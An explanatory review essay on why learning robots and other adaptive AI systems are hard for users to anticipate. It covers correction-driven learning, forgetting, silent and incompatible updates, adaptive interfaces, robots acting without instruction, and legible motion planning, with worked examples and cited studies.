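# Why Learning Systems Are Hard to Anticipate, and How Physical Signals Can Reveal Their Decisions

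## Why a system that keeps learning is hard to anticipate

A person can teach a robot arm to fit a leg to a chair by guiding it through the motion by hand. An older arm stores the positions it passed through and replays them with slight adjustments at most, so anyone who has watched it once knows what it will do next time. If somebody moves the chair, the arm still puts the leg where the chair used to be. A newer arm uses the same demonstration to infer what the task is. It should then be able to fit the other three legs and cope when the chair stands at a different angle. Nobody has shown it those motions, and the teacher cannot predict them from the lesson. That leaves a gap between what the robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned, which is the starting point of *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and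 colleagues, 2023).

The newer arm is a learning system, meaning its behaviour is learned from data and can change with new data. Its policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles, the force on its gripper) to what it does. Stored numbers called parameters determine the policy, and any change to them is an update. Some updates happen during use, such as when a person corrects the arm, and others come from the maker. A frozen model is a learned model whose parameters no longer change while it is in use.

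The user has a mental model, a private picture of what the system knows and how it will behave. People build much of their picture of a robot by watching and handling it. Researchers call this embodied interaction, which means dealing with a computing system through bodies, objects, movement and touch in a shared physical space. Paul Dourish set out its foundations in his 2001 book *Where the Action Is*. People learn some of this from implicit signals, meaning the robot's ordinary behaviour, such as its path, its speed or how hard it resists a push. They learn the rest from explicit signals, which are the lights, sounds, projections, vibrations or messages that a designer adds to inform people.

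A learning robot can surprise its user for several separate reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Dealing with a statistical model

A learned policy summarizes its training data, and its user has usually seen almost none of that data. The clearest example is a robot foundation model, a single large learned model that controls a robot across many tasks, usually from spoken or written instructions. Its makers train it on large collections of robot recordings. An owner who then teaches it a household task adds only a little data and cannot inspect the original recordings.

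In *Interacting with an Inferred World*, the computer scientist Alan Blackwell traces the difficulty to a change in what lies behind the interface. Theories of how people use computers took shape in the 1980s, partly in reaction to AI built from explicit symbols and rules. Critics such as Lucy Suchman and Terry Winograd objected that those rules ignored social context, the body and how people improvise when they act. But the rules did help users in one way, because a person had written them. Users could treat the interface as a stand-in for the designer and ask what the designer had meant.

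Machine learning answers the old objection by drawing on vast amounts of data about the real world, but it loses the merit of behaviour that a designer wrote down. The behaviour now depends on the parameters of a statistical model. Such a model often contains predictions about the user, based on other people's actions or the user's own past habits, and Blackwell argues that the outcome is frequently "perversely more difficult for the user to predict". For example, he describes the Kinect, Microsoft's motion-tracking game controller, which recognised gestures with a model built from a large database of human actions. It could shut out players with a missing limb because the data did not cover bodies like theirs.

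Learning also changes how users control a system. They can edit an explicit rule once they learn the language it is written in, but to change a learned behaviour they have to supply different data and predict what the system will infer from it. In 2002, for example, the *Wall Street Journal* printed advice for owners of the TiVo, an early digital video recorder, whose machines had wrongly inferred their sexuality. TiVo's developers briefly released a test version of a function for modifying the inferred model, then went back to refining the algorithms.

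Blackwell argues from cases and reports no experiment on how well people predict such systems. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that suggests his contrast between rules and statistics is slightly too simple. The researchers asked 800 people to teach an algorithm the borders between coloured regions on a map. Participants could click eight points per map. After each click they saw the algorithm's current borders and a score, but nobody explained how the algorithm worked. Half the participants taught a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every spot the colour of the closest clicked point. The other half taught a decision tree, a chain of if-then rules that the computer derives from the clicks.

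People did better than random clicking with both algorithms. Over twelve maps, the nearest-neighbour teachers improved markedly, while the decision-tree teachers hardly improved. These people had chosen every piece of data themselves, so hidden data cannot explain the difference. The decision tree is also the algorithm made of explicit rules, although participants saw only the borders it drew. How directly an example leads to a result seems to matter. When earlier clicks stayed visible on the map, people improved faster, but only with nearest neighbours. Göpfert and colleagues suggest that this is because the clicked points practically are the nearest-neighbour model, whereas their link to a chain of rules is less direct. In a robot's neural network, the link between example and result is even less direct than in a small decision tree.

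Professional designers have trouble too. In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues attribute this difficulty to uncertainty about what an AI system can do and the complexity of what it may output.

### How one correction changes behaviour elsewhere

If people must steer a learning system through data, a push on a robot arm is about the most natural data they can give. Suppose the arm is carrying a mug of coffee too high above the table, and a person presses it down. Under the usual control method, impedance control, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path once the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as information about what the person wants.

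Their robot rates every possible path by a few features, such as its length and the height of the cup. Each feature has a weight, and the robot plans the path with the best weighted total. When someone pushes, the software bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the force and takes the bent path as the one the person would have preferred. It then compares the features of the two paths, shifts the weights to favour the bent one, and plans the rest of the motion again. Losey and colleagues write the rule for a reward, which the robot maximises. For a cost, which it minimises, the sign flips:

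new weights = old weights − α × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

The constant α sets how much one push changes the weights. Suppose α is 1 and a path's penalty is the weighted sum of its length and the cup's height, with weights of 1 and 0.2. A push makes the path 0.3 longer and the cup 0.4 lower. The weight on length falls to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, because the person has apparently accepted a longer path. The weight on height rises to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

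Later the robot has to carry a cup along a different route, where it can choose between a short, high path (A) and a longer, lower one (B).

| Option | Length | Height | Cost before the push, weights (1, 0.2) | Cost after the push, weights (0.7, 0.6) | Cost if only the height weight changes, weights (1, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| B | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.48 | 1.92 | 2.64 |

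Before the push, the robot would have taken A. Now it takes B, though nobody taught it anything about that route. Both routes draw on the same two weights, so correcting the robot on one also teaches it about the other. Losey and colleagues reasonably count this as an advantage, because after a person has corrected the robot to move closer to one table, it will move closer to a second table without another push. But the same feature also changes the robot's behavior in places the person was not thinking about.

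As the last column of the table shows, the robot would have stayed with A if the push had changed only the weight on height. It switches to B because the push also lengthened the path, which the person may not have intended, since an arm with seven joints is hard to push in exactly the way one means to. Losey and colleagues call the result unintended learning, and tested a stricter rule that updates only the feature the push changed most. In simulations with a clumsy teacher, the stricter rule cut the average number of time steps that needed correcting from 5.24 to 3.56. In a study with twelve people, it produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, and its final result was more accurate when two features needed correcting. But when only the distance to the table was wrong, the stricter rule left that distance further from the target than the ordinary rule did.

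In a separate study by the same group, participants found the learning arm no easier to anticipate than one that merely gave way and returned to its path, though they thought it understood what they wanted far better. Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, rated both arms on a seven-point scale. For understanding what they wanted, the learning arm scored 5.10 and the other arm 1.70. For how easy it was to anticipate the arm's response to a correction, the scores were 4.70 and 4.90, with no significant difference. One participant said of the learning arm that "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode". Ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect either way.

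### Old tasks and unfamiliar scenes

If a network has only two weights, a person can work out by hand what a change to them will do. The network in a robot foundation model has far too many parameters for that, and its tasks share them. Training on a new task can therefore ruin performance on an old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured on real robot arms how much a model forgets old tasks as it learns new ones. A vision-language-action model, the usual form of robot foundation model, takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. When they trained the model on each task by itself, it scored 100 and 97.5 out of 100 on the first two of five single-arm tasks. When they trained it on all five in sequence, those scores fell to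 20 and 0. On the first two of five two-armed tasks, the scores fell from 90 each to 0 and 5. Mixing stored examples of the old tasks into the new training (experience replay) prevented nearly all of the loss. Without replay, someone who teaches the robot a fifth task has no particular reason to expect trouble with the first, and will find out only when they ask the robot to do it.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large pretrained robot models forget far less than small ones trained from scratch, and that they keep relevant knowledge of earlier tasks even when their performance drops. Zhu and colleagues think simulated tests make such models look better than they are, because the simulated tasks resemble one another and may already have been in the pretraining data. Some test procedures also calculate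 the scaling of the robot's actions from the whole series of tasks in advance, which gives the model information about later tasks. Their results on physical robot arms support this view, at least for training without replay.

Replay leaves another problem, which a user would find harder to notice. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, trained a robot model on series of simulated tasks, using replay throughout, and confirmed that it kept its earlier skills almost perfectly in the scenes it had trained on. They then tested the same skills in altered scenes, with changes to the lighting, background, camera position, object layout, robot's starting pose or wording of the instruction, or with added sensor noise. Success on earlier tasks often fell to about zero after the model had learned one or two more. On a scale where 1 is total success, the average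 drop in success in altered scenes ranged from 0.16 to 0.48 across four sets of tasks. In familiar scenes it never exceeded 0.03, and in three of the four sets performance improved slightly.

This result comes from simulation, and the robot may do better or worse in a real kitchen. But it undermines the sensible check of retesting old tasks after teaching the robot a new one. An owner who did this in the same room under the same lamp would see nothing wrong. The robot would fail later, when the room was darker or someone had moved the toaster.

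Some of a model's unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar scenes would occur even if it stopped learning. Ruiz and colleagues found that immediately after a model had learned a task, its success in altered scenes was already well below its normal level. A frozen model has the same weakness, because any learned model is an approximate summary of its training data and may rely on features that no person would name. Blackwell cites an image classifier that confidently labelled a black-and-yellow pattern a school bus, an error nobody would have predicted from watching it sort ordinary photographs. He adds that a system with a 1% error rate may be more dangerous than one with a 10% rate, because its operator stops looking out for errors.

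### Updates that users cannot trace

In the worked example, one push led to one change in the weights. Many systems instead collect several lessons and apply them all at once, and the user who gave them cannot tell which lesson caused which change, or whether the change was an improvement.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested how well people judge such changes. Their 280 participants watched a software agent move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and corrected moves they disagreed with. After each of five rounds, the system chose from a set of ready-made policies the one that best matched all the corrections so far, and offered it as the update. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse, and many updates did. In a comparison group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved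 the agent's score on the board where people had given their corrections, but averaged over eighteen boards, only 65% did.

Some participants compared the old and new policies on the board they had just been correcting. When an update had made the agent worse overall, they chose correctly between the two 42% of the time, which is below chance. Other participants, who saw the policies on the board where their scores differed most, chose correctly 73% of the time. So people can recognise a bad update if someone shows them the right comparison. Finding that comparison required scoring both policies on a set of test boards with a known rule. A family with a household robot has no such rule for what it wants, and a home is much more complex than the grid.

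The participants knew that an update had taken place, but users of a system that its maker updates remotely may not. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects behaviour without public disclosure. This includes changes to the surrounding software, such as a safety filter, even if the model's own parameters stay the same. The paper examined nine companies that offer AI models over the internet. All nine gave their models version names, but only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name referred to. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one its safety documents described. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through several versions. DeepSeek recorded upgrades in its changelog, but a customer who relied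 on the name alone would not have known about them. The study covered models served to software developers, not robots, but a robot that depended on a hosted model would have the same problem, and the changes would affect its physical actions.

### The mental model that stays behind

Even an announced update that improves a system can do harm, because the user's mental model doesn't change with it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor's trust in those predictions is now misplaced.

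Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which players sorted objects with help from an AI adviser. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also decline the advice and have the answer worked out, which earned nothing. The adviser was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could discover, such as failing on every blue square. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced the adviser with one that was right 85% of the time. Players' results improved if the new adviser made no new kinds of error, but if it did, they did worse than they would have with the old adviser, because they had to learn a new pattern.

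They therefore call an update compatible with a user's mental model if the new system is right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. They trained pairs of classifiers on data about hospital deaths, credit risk and repeat offending, using 200 examples for the first of each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second always performed better, but in the worst pair it misclassified 60% of the cases that the first had classified correctly.

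*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes how each success or failure that users witness can shift what they expect of a system. A user who has seen a system do one task well may also be too confident that it can do a substantially different one. When a robot is updated, the user's expectations can therefore be out of date in one respect and too broad in another. Experience will eventually correct them, but the user has to see the errors first. Each error cost 16 cents in the game, but with a robot arm, the user may learn of a new error when the arm hits something.

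### Four answers

Engineers and designers have four main ways to make a learning system easier to anticipate. They can limit how much the system changes, by freezing the model during use or restricting what an update may alter. They can shape a robot's movement so that onlookers can tell from its path where it is going. They can add lights, projections or touch signals that show what the robot has learned. Or they can give the AI a physical form that people can pick up, push and rearrange, so that they learn how it behaves by handling it.

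## The case for limiting how much the system changes

The simplest way to keep a user's mental model accurate is not to change the system. A cook turns the right stove knob without looking, and a typist no longer hunts for letters, because each has made the same movement hundreds of times with the same result. Rearranging the controls makes that practice useless and can send the hand to the wrong place. A user who can predict a tool needs no explanation of it, so a stable machine needs fewer displays and messages than a changing one.

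### Direct manipulation against agents

When learning software was new to most people, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* whether people should operate software themselves or delegate to programs that learn their habits. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the result at once and can undo it. He showed a film catalogue in which every film was a dot on a chart. Moving a slider removed long or old films within a tenth of a second.

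Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He wanted users to feel in control so that they could answer for their decisions, and he thought talk of intelligent agents made it less clear who was to blame when a computer failed. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, he replied that people cannot solve problems in an emergency and "can only do what's rehearsed and predictable". He added that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it might have helped. The point about rehearsal is probably the best argument for stability in a robot, since rehearsing an emergency helps only if the machine responds as it did in the rehearsal.

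Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory built software agents, programs that learn a person's interests and act without being asked. One agent, Letizia, followed the links on a web page ahead of the reader and pointed out pages the reader might like. Maes argued that the web was too large and changeable for anyone to manage with sliders, and that most new users had no training. She also argued that overloaded people have to delegate, just as she wouldn't fix her own car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it.

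By the end, Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title suggests. Maes accepted that users must understand an agent and be able to bypass it, and said she had deliberately worked on tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting a dull web page, does little harm. Shneiderman accepted adaptation "below the table". For example, a car's engine control constantly adjusts to temperature and fuel mixture, but a driver who presses the accelerator still gets the response she expects.

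Shneiderman's concession makes his position more practical, because designers only have to keep the system's visible behaviour the same and can change whatever the user never notices. A robot arm could keep adjusting its motors as its joints wear, as long as it still took the same route to the shelf. In a learned policy, though, the same parameters affect many behaviours, as the coffee-cup example showed, so an engineer cannot easily limit an update to changes the user won't notice.

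### Experiments with changing toolbars

Shneiderman ended by asking for experiments with real users, and researchers ran several on toolbars and menus. *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006) compared two ways of making the buttons a person was likely to need easier to reach. A "split" interface copied them into a separate area and left the originals in place, while a "moving" interface put them beside their original places. The split version was faster than an ordinary toolbar. The moving version was not reliably faster, and users complained that it was unstable. Both worked better when 70% of their predictions were correct than when only 30% were.

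That left open whether people need a system to guess well or to behave predictably. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, varied the two separately. They added an eight-button toolbar to a version of Microsoft Word and asked 23 people to find and click buttons in sets of 60. The added toolbar held the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. In the predictable version, it showed the eight most recently used buttons, a rule most participants worked out. In the unpredictable version, its contents changed at random to imitate a learning algorithm that nobody can follow. Every participant tried all four combinations.

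| Extra toolbar | Time per set (seconds) | Used when it held the right button | Frustrating (1–7) | In control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 | 69% | 4.23 | 3.19 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 | 89% | 2.55 | 4.27 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 | 73% | 3.50 | 4.41 |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 | 84% | 2.73 | 5.05 |

Accuracy mattered more than predictability for getting the work done. Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% cut the average time by about 10%, while predictability made no significant difference to speed or to how often people used the toolbar. Accuracy also made the toolbar seem more useful and less frustrating. Predictability improved people's sense of control and their ratings of how well they knew when the toolbar would have what they needed, which rose from an average of 2.30 to 3.74. The researchers had expected predictability to have the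 larger effect on satisfaction and use. People worked faster with the random but more accurate toolbar than with the predictable but less accurate one, and they found it more useful.

This is a problem for the case for stability, but it applies less to robots than it first seems to. The ordinary toolbars never moved, so when the extra one didn't help, participants lost only a glance and could take the route they already knew. A robot arm usually has no fixed version to fall back on, and a wrong guess can have worse consequences than a wasted glance. Together, the two experiments support adding adaptation alongside something fixed much more than they support replacing it.

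People often thought the random toolbar was behaving purposefully and trying to help them. When users form a mental model of a machine, they apparently find reasons for its changes even when there are none.

### Updates that keep what worked

If a system must change, its maker can at least try to preserve what users have come to rely on. Bansal and colleagues, who gave the hospital example, measure how well an update does this with a compatibility score:

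compatibility = cases that both the old and new systems get right ÷ cases that the old system gets right

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The score matters because of the payments in the game, where a player gains 4 cents for accepting good advice and loses 16 for accepting bad advice. Suppose a player faces 100 decisions. The old adviser is right on 80 and wrong on the other 20, which are all blue squares, so the player accepts its advice except on blue squares and earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents.

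Two possible updates are each right 85 times. Update A gets the same 80 cases right as the old adviser, plus the five largest blue squares. Update B gets every blue square right but fails on 15 red triangles that the old adviser got right.

| Adviser | Right out of 100 | Compatibility | Earnings with the old mental model | Earnings once the player has adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | – | 320 cents | 320 cents |
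| Update A | 85 | 80/80 = 1 | 320 cents | 340 cents |
| Update B | 85 | 65/80 = 0.81 | 20 cents | 340 cents |

With update B, a player who still avoids blue squares and trusts everything else accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, earning 260 − 240 = 20 cents. Both updates earn the same once the player has adjusted, so they differ only during the transition. Ten decisions made with the outdated mental model cost her 30 cents on average compared with the old adviser. After she adjusts, each decision earns only 0.2 cents more than it did with the old adviser, so she needs 150 decisions to recover the loss.

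Bansal and colleagues also changed the training procedure to include an extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right. The developer chooses how heavily to weight this penalty. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, a summary of the work for general readers, reports that developers can train a more compatible update without losing much accuracy. When compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, it recommends explaining to users how the model has changed.

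Recent updates to language models suggest that developers still have reason to worry. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how well a passage of text answers a search query. They gave every version the same instructions and compared its grades with human ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had graded correctly. Llama 3.1 misjudged 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had graded correctly, although overall agreement rose by more than half.

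An update could also help one user and hurt another. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement on one set of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% when the instructions asked for a grade directly, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% when the instructions had the model work through a list of questions first. An update could therefore hurt someone who had carefully worked out the best way to instruct the older model.

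It would help if the system could warn people which answers an update is likely to spoil. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a warning in six updates of smaller open models. They call it a negative flip when the old version got a case right and the new one gets it wrong. The share of the old version's successes that flip is one minus the compatibility score, so it would be 19% for update B. On one set of short programming tasks, each update tested broke between 17 and 40 solutions that had worked before. In another test, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

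The best warning sign depended on the task. The new model's confidence was the most useful for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, measuring how differently the two versions rated the same answer often helped. Sheng and Lu suggest sending the riskiest questions back to the old model, but they have demonstrated this only as a proof of concept. Someone must also keep the old model running, which customers of a hosted system cannot count on.

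These tests used text models, and a robot's updates may go better or worse. But the same measure is easy to apply to robots. Before releasing an update, a robot's maker could run the old and new policies on the same tasks and report how many of the old policy's successes the new one repeats, along with the average score that makers usually advertise.

### Changing only when the gain is worth the relearning

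Before making a change, a designer can also account for how much the user would have to relearn. *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Todi, Bailly and colleagues, 2021) does this for menus. After each session, the software records which items the user chose and estimates how well the user remembers where each item is, giving more weight to frequent and recent choices. It then simulates possible actions, such as moving an item, swapping two groups or doing nothing.

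For each change, the software predicts how long the person will take to find what she wants using each of three ways of searching: reading down from the top, skipping to the relevant group, and going straight to the remembered place. If an item is no longer where she expects it, the prediction includes a fixed time penalty for the surprise and a slower reading speed afterwards. In the most cautious setting, the software scores each change by the way of searching that benefits least, so a change that helps a careful reader but confuses someone relying on memory gets a low score.

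It also plans several changes ahead, because a change slows people down most while they are relearning the menu. Suppose that moving a popular item to the top saves a user 0.7 seconds each time she picks it, and that she picks it in 60% of her selections. The move pushes down seven other items, which together account for 30%. Each of those takes her 1.5 seconds longer to find at first, but only 0.1 seconds longer once she has learned the new order. In the first session she loses an average of 0.03 seconds per selection (0.6 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.5 = −0.03). Later she saves an average of 0.39 seconds (0.6 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39). The move is therefore worthwhile only if she will use the menu long enough for the later savings to exceed the early loss.

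Todi and colleagues tested the method with 18 people, who each used three kinds of 15-item menu: one that never changed, one that moved frequently chosen items upwards, and one that followed the planner. Average selection times were 2,283 milliseconds for the fixed menu, 2,298 for the frequency-based menu and 2,162 for the planned one. Reordering by frequency therefore saved no time overall, while planning saved about 5%. Fifteen people noticed that the frequency-based menu was changing, but only two noticed how. Some said the reordering confused them and kept them from remembering where items were. Participants noticed that the planned menu had brought related items together and found this helpful.

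The improvement is small, and the test somewhat favoured the method. The menus began in random order, which left plenty to fix, and nobody made more than 60 selections from any one menu, too few to form the habits that come with years of use. The method also depends on a good model of how people search menus, which was available from decades of research. A household robot would need a model of how long its owner takes to get used to a new route around the kitchen, which is much harder to write down. Even so, the principle is sound for robots. Designers should weigh the owner's relearning against the benefit of a change, and "no change" should always be an option.

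### What a fixed system gives up

Maes's objection still stands, because a system that never changes cannot adapt to anyone. *Robust and continuous machine learning of usage habits to adapt digital interfaces* (Petit and Chêne, 2025) cites research that weakens the usual reply, that users can adjust the settings themselves. That research shows users often fail to do so, and their habits change anyway. Older people and people with disabilities may need adjustments that no designer foresaw. Petit and Chêne, who work at the telecoms company Orange, propose software that learns one person's habits continuously from each action, but so far they have tested it only in simulation.

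They too want caution, and follow the rule that a system unsure of the user's intention should do less but do it correctly. One of their examples shows how easily a system can be too sure. Suppose a cue is right 99% of the time, both when a person is about to do something and when she isn't. If she does it only once in a thousand occasions, she will be about to do it only about one in ten times the cue appears, so a robot that acted on the cue would usually be wrong.

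Lam, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Objectives*, defend personalisation more boldly. Their software watches what a person is doing on screen, writes down a guess at her current goal, such as clarifying the introduction to a paper, and builds a small tool for it. She can read the goal and change it. They concede that adaptive interfaces have suffered from unpredictability and loss of control, and that their own still has some of these problems. But they think much of the trouble came from rearranging a fixed set of functions, whereas adding a new tool with a visible purpose doesn't disrupt anything the user has learned. In their experiments, people preferred outputs made this way to a standard language model's in 66% to 86% of comparisons. This is good evidence that personalisation is worth having, but little evidence about whether it is predictable, since people can like a result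 they did not expect.

Users also cannot correct a fixed system. If a robot that cannot learn carries the coffee too high, its owner has to push it down every morning. Giving up learning may bring little benefit, since people in the small study of robot arms described earlier did not find the fixed arm easier to anticipate than the one that learned.

A compromise is to let the system collect corrections but apply them only at set times, after testing, with a way to undo them. Regulators have adopted related ideas, including limits on machines that evolve and advance approval of planned changes to medical devices. The drawback for owners is that a correction made one day may not take effect until the following week.

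### Frozen robots that act without being asked

Freezing a policy keeps its rule from changing, but the user still has to discover what the rule does with inputs she has never tried. Jang, Choi and colleagues examined a basic case, in which nobody has asked the robot to do anything, in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026). They ran six frozen vision-language-action models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Each model started from the same 200 arrangements of objects, and only the instruction varied.

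With proper instructions, the six models completed the right task in 75.5% to 96.0% of trials. With an empty instruction they should have stayed still, but all six moved in every trial. Five of them completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of trials. The sixth rarely completed anything, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 trials.

The likely reason is that the training data contains no examples of waiting. Every recording starts with an instruction and shows a robot carrying it out, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. Jang and colleagues ran further tests on two versions of GR00T, a robot model from the chip company NVIDIA, and found that the instruction determined which task the robot did but not whether it started. When told to do a different task in the same kitchen, the models did it in 92% and 96% of trials. When told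 to do something impossible, such as "paint the cabinet red", they never held still, and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of trials. An owner who had given only sensible instructions would reasonably conclude that the robot does what it is told.

Stability helps a little here. Without an instruction, each model tended towards the same one or two tasks, so an owner could in time learn to expect them. She still could not reliably predict what the model would do on a given occasion, because the models use random numbers to generate their movements, and the same starting arrangement often led to a different outcome when those numbers changed.

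The researchers also tried three remedies. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six models, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before. The second remedy compared the first movements a model produced for the given instruction with those it produced for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked for five models, but on the sixth it blocked 22% of genuine instructions and let through 34% of trials with the nonsense instruction "xxx".

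The third remedy was to retrain one of the GR00T models with examples of holding still. Afterwards it completed no tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless, but the arm often drifted. The researchers repeated the training three times, changing only the random starting conditions. One version stayed in place in at least 87.5% of trials with every empty or meaningless instruction, while another did so in between 1% and 57%, depending on the wording. When the instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen, all three versions still completed some task in 66% to 70% of trials.

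The researchers tested this in only one simulated kitchen and did not measure harm. A switch that blocks movement until a command arrives would keep the robot from acting on an empty instruction, but not on a stray remark from the next room or its owner's request for a cup that is no longer there.

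## The case for movement that shows the robot's goal

When a robot starts a task that nobody requested, its owner can stop it if she can tell early enough what it is doing. Her first evidence is usually the way it moves. People already read movement this way. For example, a pedestrian judges from a car's braking whether she can cross. A designer can make a robot's movement easier to read by choosing paths that show where it is going. This takes no extra hardware, and the owner doesn't have to know what the robot has learned.

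### Two inferences in opposite directions

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argued that predictability and legibility are different properties of motion and often conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches the path an observer expects when she already knows the robot's goal. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the path. Roboticists had previously assumed that a robot that moves as people expect would also make its intentions clear.

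Suppose two bottles stand close together and the robot is about to pick up the one on the right. Someone who knows this expects it to reach straight for the bottle. But the first half of a straight reach tells an observer who doesn't know the goal very little, because a reach for the left bottle would look much the same. The robot would reveal its goal sooner if it swung out to the right, but anyone who already knew the goal would wonder why it was taking a longer path. This conflict disappears if the bottles are far apart, because a straight reach is both expected and clear.

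Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare movement that shows the robot's goal to neat handwriting. People make an effort to write neatly when others will read it, but write quickly and out of habit in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would be surprised to find neat handwriting.

### Scoring a path

The mathematics starts from an idea in psychology called the principle of rational action, which holds that people expect anyone pursuing a goal to do so efficiently. A cost function, C, gives every possible path a number, and a lower number means a more efficient path in the observer's eyes. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost, and any other path gets the score

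predictability = exp(−C)

so each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

For legibility, the robot needs a model of how the observer guesses the goal. Call the starting point S and the robot's present position Q, and let V(Q, G) be the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to a goal G. The probability that the observer gives to G is then

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q, G)) ÷ exp(−V(S, G))

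P(G) is how likely she thought the goal was beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The formula takes the most efficient route to G that begins with the robot's path so far and compares it with the most efficient route from the start. If the robot's path would be an inefficient way to reach the left bottle, that bottle becomes less likely to be the goal.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement:

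legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the total duration. This makes early moments count most, because observers can see the goal by the end of the reach.

For an example that can be worked by hand, let C be the length of the path. The experiments instead used squared speed added up over the movement, which also favours going straight to the goal. The robot starts at (0, 0) and is heading for goal A at (1, 4), but it could also be heading for goal B at (−1, 4), and the observer initially thinks the two equally likely. Both goals are 4.12 units from the start, and the path so far has the same length whichever goal the robot is after. These terms therefore cancel, and the observer's estimate depends only on the remaining distance to each goal.

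Halfway along the direct path, at (0.5, 2), the robot is 2.06 from A and 2.50 from B. The observer gives A a probability of exp(−2.06) ÷ (exp(−2.06) + exp(−2.50)), or about 0.61. If the robot instead passes through (1.5, 2), it is still 2.06 from A at that point but 3.20 from B, and the probability is about 0.76. The table also includes a much wider detour. Its legibility estimates are based on three moments, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, weighted 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

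| Path to A | Length | Predictability | Probability of A, quarter way | Halfway | Three quarters | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.12 | 0.0162 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Through (1.5, 2) | 4.56 | 0.0104 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Through (4, 2) | 8.08 | 0.0003 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The modest detour makes the path about 11% longer and cuts its predictability by about a third. The wide detour nearly doubles the path's length but gets the best legibility score. That score is misleading, because a person who saw the robot set off almost sideways would probably not just compare A with B. She might decide that the robot was broken or had some other goal, and the formula leaves out both possibilities.

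*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore lets the robot increase legibility only while the cost stays within a limit, C ≤ β. Once a path reaches the limit, the rule acts as a penalty, and the software in effect maximises legibility − λC, with λ just large enough to hold the cost at β. In the example, a limit of 5 would allow the modest detour and rule out the wide one.

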